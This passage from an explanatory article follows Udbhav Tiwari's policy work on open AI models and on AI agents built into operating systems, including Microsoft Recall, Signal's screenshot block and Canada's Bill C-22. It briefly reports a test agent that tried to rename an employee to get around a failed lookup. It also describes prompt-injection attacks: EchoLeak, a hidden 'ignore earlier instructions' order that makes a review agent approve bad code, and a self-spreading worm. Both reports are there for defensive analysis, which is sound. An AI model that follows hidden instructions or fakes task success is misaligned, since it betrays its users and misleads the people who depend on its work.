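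Cruz also asked each witness in writing about the Take It Down Act, which would make platforms remove non-consensual sexual images after a complaint. In 2021 Tiwari had called a similar Indian requirement overbroad because it applied without an order from a court or agency. In his reply to Cruz, he said that Mozilla was "extremely supportive" of the bill's goals and did not repeat the objection. Calo, who also supported the bill, suggested a provision to deter bad-faith complaints.

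Congress did not pass the American Privacy Rights Act before its term ended in January 2025, so the bill lapsed.

### How far openness protects privacy

Tiwari told the senators that openness was "an essential ingredient" of privacy in AI. He reasoned that openness improves transparency, and that outsiders cannot hold a company to a privacy standard without knowing what data it collects and how it uses that data.

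This works better for some parts of the stack than others. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them whose emails or medical records the developer used. Access does let a researcher prompt the model to see whether it repeats personal details, but finding none would not show that the training data contained none. Basdevant and colleagues themselves warned against assuming that weights are better to share for privacy reasons.

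Releasing weights can even harm privacy. Welch told the hearing that researchers had tricked ChatGPT into revealing email addresses and passwords from its training data. A company that runs its own model can try to block such tricks, but a developer that has released the weights cannot make everyone install a correction. Publishing the training data would let outsiders check it, but would also expose the people the check is meant to protect.

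A detailed description of the data avoids both problems. It could cover where the data came from, how the developer obtained and filtered them, and whether people consented. The Open Source Initiative requires much of this, and a privacy law could require it for closed models too. So the openness Tiwari's argument requires is mainly disclosure about data, which a company can provide without releasing its model's weights.

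Open weights do help privacy in another way, because people can download a model and run it on their own machines without sending their questions or documents to anyone. Tiwari cited Llamafile, a Mozilla project that makes this easier. A company can also put a closed model on a user's device, but the user depends on that company to offer one.

### Licensing and models that nobody can recall

Tiwari's statement asked Congress to avoid "restrictive licensing regimes", which would require developers to get the government's permission to build or release a model. He thought these could stifle competition, especially from small firms and open source developers. He did not elaborate, but Reed told Senator John Thune that the companies with the most lawyers would get the licences and the market would settle down to "three, four, maybe five competitors". Senator Eric Schmitt had the same worry. On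 licensing, Mozilla therefore agreed with Republicans who wanted much less regulation of AI than it did.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed such a regime in September 2023. Under their framework, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have needed a licence from an independent oversight body. A narrow definition of "sophisticated" would have spared most small firms from applying for licences themselves. But some of Reed's members build their products on open models that other developers have released. They would have had fewer models to choose from if the regulator refused licences or if developers stopped publishing their weights to avoid the process.

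Open-weight developers have a particular reason to fear licensing, because a regulator will probably want the licence holder to answer for how people use the model, and a developer that has given the weights away can't do that.

Supporters of restrictions also start from the fact that a company cannot control the copies of a model that others hold once it has released the weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, ban a user, or correct a fault that it discovers later. Basdevant and colleagues reported research showing that a malicious user can undo a released model's safety training with very cheap additional training. A developer that withholds a model by mistake can still release it later, but it cannot take back a release. Some scholars therefore think that developers should not release the most advanced models at all. They prefer "structured access",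 under which people use a model through the developer's servers and the developer limits what they can do.

In the OpenUK interview, Tiwari answered that studies calling open source AI too risky "often lack objectivity". He said a more scientific approach would find very few major risks from open models that the internet did not already pose. This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and closed models. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had made the argument more carefully that February, and in many cases found the evidence of added risk lacking.

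This is the right comparison to make, but the answer depends on the model. A finding about the open models of early 2024 is weak evidence about much more capable ones, and the comparison is only useful if a developer makes it before release. Tiwari does not seem to have published anything specifically on catastrophic AI risk, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so it is hard to say what evidence would change his mind. He did tell OpenUK that responsible release practices could mitigate some of the risks, and that the next Convening would probably focus on safety.

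In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecoms policy, reached a similar view. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

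## AI agents in operating systems: the case made at Signal

Signal keeps very little data about its users, but it does not control the phones and computers they read their messages on. After joining Signal, Tiwari began to argue that the companies that control these devices were undermining encrypted apps by building AI agents into their operating systems. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, using other programs and data.

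Tiwari and Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, made the case most fully in their talk *AI Agent, AI Spy* on 29 December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly meeting of hackers in Hamburg. According to an automatic transcript, Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker first explained how agents work. Tiwari then spoke for about 15 minutes on Microsoft's Recall and on attacks against agents, and Whittaker later presented the argument about reliability and the remedies. They had worked on the subject for over a year with Joshua Lund, a senior technologist at Signal, so we cannot infer who first had each idea from who presented it.

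### How a private message ends up in a database

Recall is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and makes the pictures searchable. It runs on computers with a special chip for AI models. Tiwari's example was a user trying to remember a restaurant, possibly Korean, that Alice had mentioned in a chat. Suppose the user is Bob, and he has turned Recall on:

1. Alice's message reaches Bob's computer under end-to-end encryption.
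2. Bob's computer decrypts the message and shows it on the screen.
3. Recall photographs the screen, and an AI model on the computer extracts the text and adds it to a searchable index.
4. Weeks later Bob asks about a Korean restaurant, and Recall finds the screenshot.

The encryption has worked as designed, but Alice's words are now in a database that neither she nor Signal agreed to. The screenshot would remain even if she had set the message to delete itself.

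An agent may not need a screenshot, because it can take text from the interfaces that screen readers use. Whittaker added that agents using the most capable models send what they read to a company's server. They therefore lack the protection that Firefox's translator gets from running on the user's device.

Stored screenshots attract attackers because they save them work. A thief who wants somebody's messages, bank details and medical records would normally have to get into several programs, but Recall puts whatever appeared on the screen in one place, already converted to text. Tiwari said the database also had a table for the time spent in each app, and an empty table apparently meant for sorting activity into topics such as medical, financial and travel.

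The risk resembles the one he saw in India's central surveillance databases, but the talk's abstract goes too far in calling Recall a "centralized" target. Each Recall database is on one person's computer, so an attacker has to break into the computers one at a time.

### Microsoft's redesign and Signal's block

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, and security researchers soon pointed out that it kept its records in unencrypted files. The company withdrew it and released a new version about 11 months later. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*, the new version is off unless the user turns it on, encrypts its records, filters out some sensitive content such as financial information, and requires the user to sign in with Windows Hello, which can recognise a face or fingerprint.

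Tiwari accepted that these changes make it almost impossible to get the records from an encrypted computer that is not in use, but he objected that malicious software can wait until the owner has signed in.

Later work by the security researcher Alexander Hagenah supports him. In March 2026 Hagenah sent Microsoft a tool that inserts code into a Windows program and collects Recall's content after the protected store has decrypted it. The tool does not need administrator rights, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. In Hagenah's view, the store is well protected but the program that receives the decrypted content is not.

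Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, because the attacker must already be running software as the signed-in user. It also said that access times out and Recall limits repeated queries, as PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reported. Microsoft is right that such an attacker can do a great deal of harm without Recall, including taking new screenshots, but Recall also gives the attacker everything it saved before the infection.

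In May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default, as Joshua Lund explained in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025). Windows lets a program mark its window as copyright-protected, which makes the window appear blank in screenshots. Netflix uses the same protection to stop people from recording films. Lund wrote that Microsoft had given app developers no setting for keeping their apps out of Recall, although Recall already ignored private browsing windows.

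The block prevents users from sharing their Signal window in a video call and may stop screen readers for blind people from working. Users can turn it off after a warning. Tiwari told the Congress that the block was like treating a bullet wound with a bandage, because Microsoft could change how Windows behaves in any update. The block also works only on the computer where it is switched on. If Bob disables it, Recall on his computer can copy Alice's messages even if she keeps the block on.

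### How prompt injection turns an agent against its user

If Bob uses an AI agent, an attacker may be able to get his data without putting malicious software on his computer. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. Tiwari explained that a language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one body of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. If Bob asks an agent to summarise ten websites, one of them may contain an instruction to upload his browsing history, written in white text on a white background.

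Tiwari gave three cases:

- EchoLeak affected Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sent an email, which the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot to summarise unread mail, Copilot read the hidden instructions and could send private data to the attacker's server.
- PromptPwnd affected agents that review changes to software. Hidden text told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and approve a change, which could let faulty code into a product.
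- Morris II was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Its instructions told the AI system to copy them into further emails as well as to steal data.

Security engineers call an agent in this position a "confused deputy". It acts with the user's authority, so the computer lets it open files and send emails. The danger grows when one agent can read private messages, read material from strangers and send data out.

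Tiwari said that such attacks would always be possible unless companies radically changed how they design these systems and build them into operating systems. His three cases are weaker evidence than he suggested. They all came from researchers, so they show that the weakness is real but not how often criminals exploit it. Companies also fixed those specific faults, though he called this a "cat-and-mouse game". His advice for the meantime is better supported, because an agent that has no access to Signal can't leak Signal messages, even if an attacker misleads it.

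### The argument about reliability

Whittaker then turned to what she called the mathematics of failure. If a task has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. She gave the example of an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and a 30-step task, such as arranging a trip from Paris to a nightclub in Berlin. The agent would complete the task about 21 per cent of the time.

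| Success at each step | Over 10 steps | Over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

Her calculation is correct, and LeVasseur (2026) gives the same result in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, an account of the talk. But Whittaker then described a system that fails 96 times out of 100, while a success rate of 21 per cent means about 79 failures. A figure of 96 fits an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step, which she may have had in mind, since she had just called 95 per cent generous.

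The formula also leaves out an agent's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. If an agent with 95 per cent accuracy corrects four in five of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 99 per cent, and it finishes the 30-step task 74 per cent of the time. Correction does not help with steps the agent can't undo, such as sending a message or buying a ticket.

Whittaker supported the theory with a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who gave agents the work of a simulated company. The best models failed 70 per cent of the time. One agent could not find the employee it was supposed to contact, so it tried to rename another employee to match. The test was fair evidence about those models, but it is now out of date. Agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that involve far more than 30 steps and would take a skilled person a day or more.

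This matters little to the rest of the talk. Whittaker called the calculation a detour and said it was not a security or privacy problem. Even a perfectly reliable agent would have to read Alice's message to use it. Better agents may make the privacy problem worse, because people will trust them with more.

### Four remedies

In the abstract, Tiwari and Whittaker proposed four measures, which they called a "tourniquet" rather than a cure:

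- Developers could mark an app as sensitive, and agents would have no access to it by default.
- Users could allow or refuse an agent's access to each app separately.
- Companies would disclose in plain language what data an agent reads, and how they use and protect it.
- Researchers who look for faults in these systems would have encouragement and legal protection.

On stage, Whittaker presented a slightly different list of three proposals. First, she asked companies to stop "reckless deployment". Second, she proposed that an agent should be able to inspect an app only if the app's developer had declared it compatible in a signed file. Third, she called for better technical documentation and a live log for users, with entries such as "agent read budget". She left out app-by-app permission and mentioned research only when she asked the audience to publicise faults responsibly.

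The first measure would help Signal the most, but it raises the question of whether the developer or the user should decide. Bob owns the computer and may want his agent to search his chats. A developer's veto could also serve a company that wants to stop its customers from moving their data to a rival. In a July 2025 interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), Whittaker noted that Spotify would not want an agent to give other companies its listening data. She treated this as a reason for developers to worry about agents, but customers may disagree.

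The best argument for the veto is that a conversation belongs to more than one person, so Bob can consent for himself but not for Alice. Signal's screenshot block is a reasonable compromise because it protects both of them by default and lets Bob turn it off only after a warning. The second measure would extend that choice to every app.

Disclosure is a weaker protection. LeVasseur, who admired the talk, feared a "transparency deluge" that nobody would read, and doubted that disclosure would help much with software whose behaviour is hard to predict. A log can help uncover a theft, but only after the agent has sent the data.

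### What the companies have done

The companies' best argument is that agents are useful because they have wide access. Whittaker conceded this when she said that an agent with less data is less able to act for its user. An agent booking a trip may need a calendar, a bank card and an airline account, and if it stops to ask permission each time, the user might as well do the booking. People who find computers hard to use, including some of the blind users whom Signal's block inconveniences, may benefit most from agents. The interviewer in July, Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, suggested that Signal could stay outside the world of agents while other apps joined it. That is close to what Signal wants, and the companies would lose little by agreeing to it.

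Microsoft has adopted parts of the programme. Recall is off by default and leaves out private browsing windows, and users can choose which apps it captures, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has simply given us no other option*. Microsoft also accepted Hagenah's report for review, though this falls short of legal protection for researchers. Signal most wanted a proper setting for developers, with sensitive apps closed by default, and Microsoft is not known to have provided one. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* reported that the University of Pennsylvania still thought the risks serious enough to urge its administrators to disable Recall.

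Tiwari said that Google and Apple had shown plans for similar agents without saying much about the risks. Neither company is known to have blocked its agents from encrypted messengers by default. Apple does let outside researchers inspect the software on the servers that run its larger AI models, and pays them for finding faults, but it began doing so before the talk.

Tiwari has relied less on the companies' goodwill than the abstract does. At the CyberSweden conference, he said the screenshot block was necessary "until regulators act", according to Chalmers' *Signal and the fight for private communication*. One of the four principles he gave there was that regulation should require operating system companies to respect an app's privacy choices.

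### Sweden, Canada and the threat to leave

Governments can also obtain messages without breaking the encryption. Sweden has considered legislation that could require access to encrypted messages, and Signal said it would leave the country rather than comply. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, noted that the bill had not passed by May 2026.

Canada's Bill C-22 would let the government order messaging services and other providers to build ways for police and intelligence agencies to obtain data. Tiwari testified about the bill by video before a House of Commons committee on 2 June 2026. Two days later he gave the closing talk at OrangeCon, a Dutch security conference, on "Signal and the Platformization of Surveillance", according to the programme on pretalx.

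He told the committee that the government could use the bill to make Signal add a hidden member to a private group. When Alice writes to a group, her app encrypts the message so that each member can read it. If Signal secretly added a police account, the app would encrypt the message for that account too. The encryption would be intact, as it is with Recall, but someone Alice did not choose would be reading her messages.

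His other main objection was to storing metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The bill would have let the government require services to keep these records for up to a year. Signal keeps only a user's phone number, the date the account was created and the time it last connected. Tiwari pointed out that metadata can reveal which clinic a person called or which journalist they trusted. An amendment in June cut the period to six months, but Signal would still have to start collecting records it has deliberately avoided.

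Tiwari wanted parliament to drop all of Part 2, which contains these powers. Failing that, he asked for a court to approve each order in advance, for independent experts to assess its security, and for a ban on weakening encryption or forcing companies to collect new metadata.

Supporters of the bill answered that police chiefs across Canada needed faster access to evidence, and that officers would still have to meet legal conditions before seeing the stored data. A spokesman for the public safety minister said the bill would not require companies to decrypt end-to-end encrypted services or create "backdoors", according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal: We won’t comply with Canadian surveillance bill* (2026). anoni.net's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) reported that the government argued in its briefing notes that providers could refuse a demand that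 would introduce a "systemic vulnerability".

Much therefore depends on what counts as systemic. Officials could describe adding a hidden member as a measure against one group of suspects. Tiwari replies that Signal would have to build the ability to add hidden members to any group, and that a hostile state or criminal could then find and use it. His argument is persuasive as engineering, but the question would be easier to settle if the bill itself ruled out such orders.

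On 3 December 2026 the Senate rejected, by 49 votes to 13, an amendment that would have stopped the government from using Part 2 to make providers decrypt information or weaken end-to-end encryption. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, reported that Senator Tony Dean said the amendment would erode police powers and was unnecessary because the bill did not affect such encryption. If Dean was right that the bill did not affect it, the amendment would not have reduced police powers.

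Senator Pierre Dalphond asked why Canada should demand less of Signal than the United States does, since the decryption clause follows an American law. Geist replied that the American law covers telecommunications carriers and expressly excludes messaging services.

Tiwari told the House committee that Signal would leave a market rather than betray its users. In October, however, he said that Signal had never deliberately cut off any country, Riehl (2026) reported in *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won’t comply*. Instead, it refuses to comply, and the government may then order internet providers to restrict the app, as has happened in Russia and China. By that account, Signal also stayed in Australia after the country's 2018 law, which Tiwari had described to the committee as a similar regime. Canada might likewise pass the bill and never enforce it against Signal, though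 he thought such a stalemate very unlikely.

The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 and sent it back to the House with amendments. The most important amendment would let the government impose an obligation only if ministers were satisfied that it was necessary and proportionate. Tiwari had wanted the same test for India's security agencies in 2020. The Canadian government opposes the amendment.
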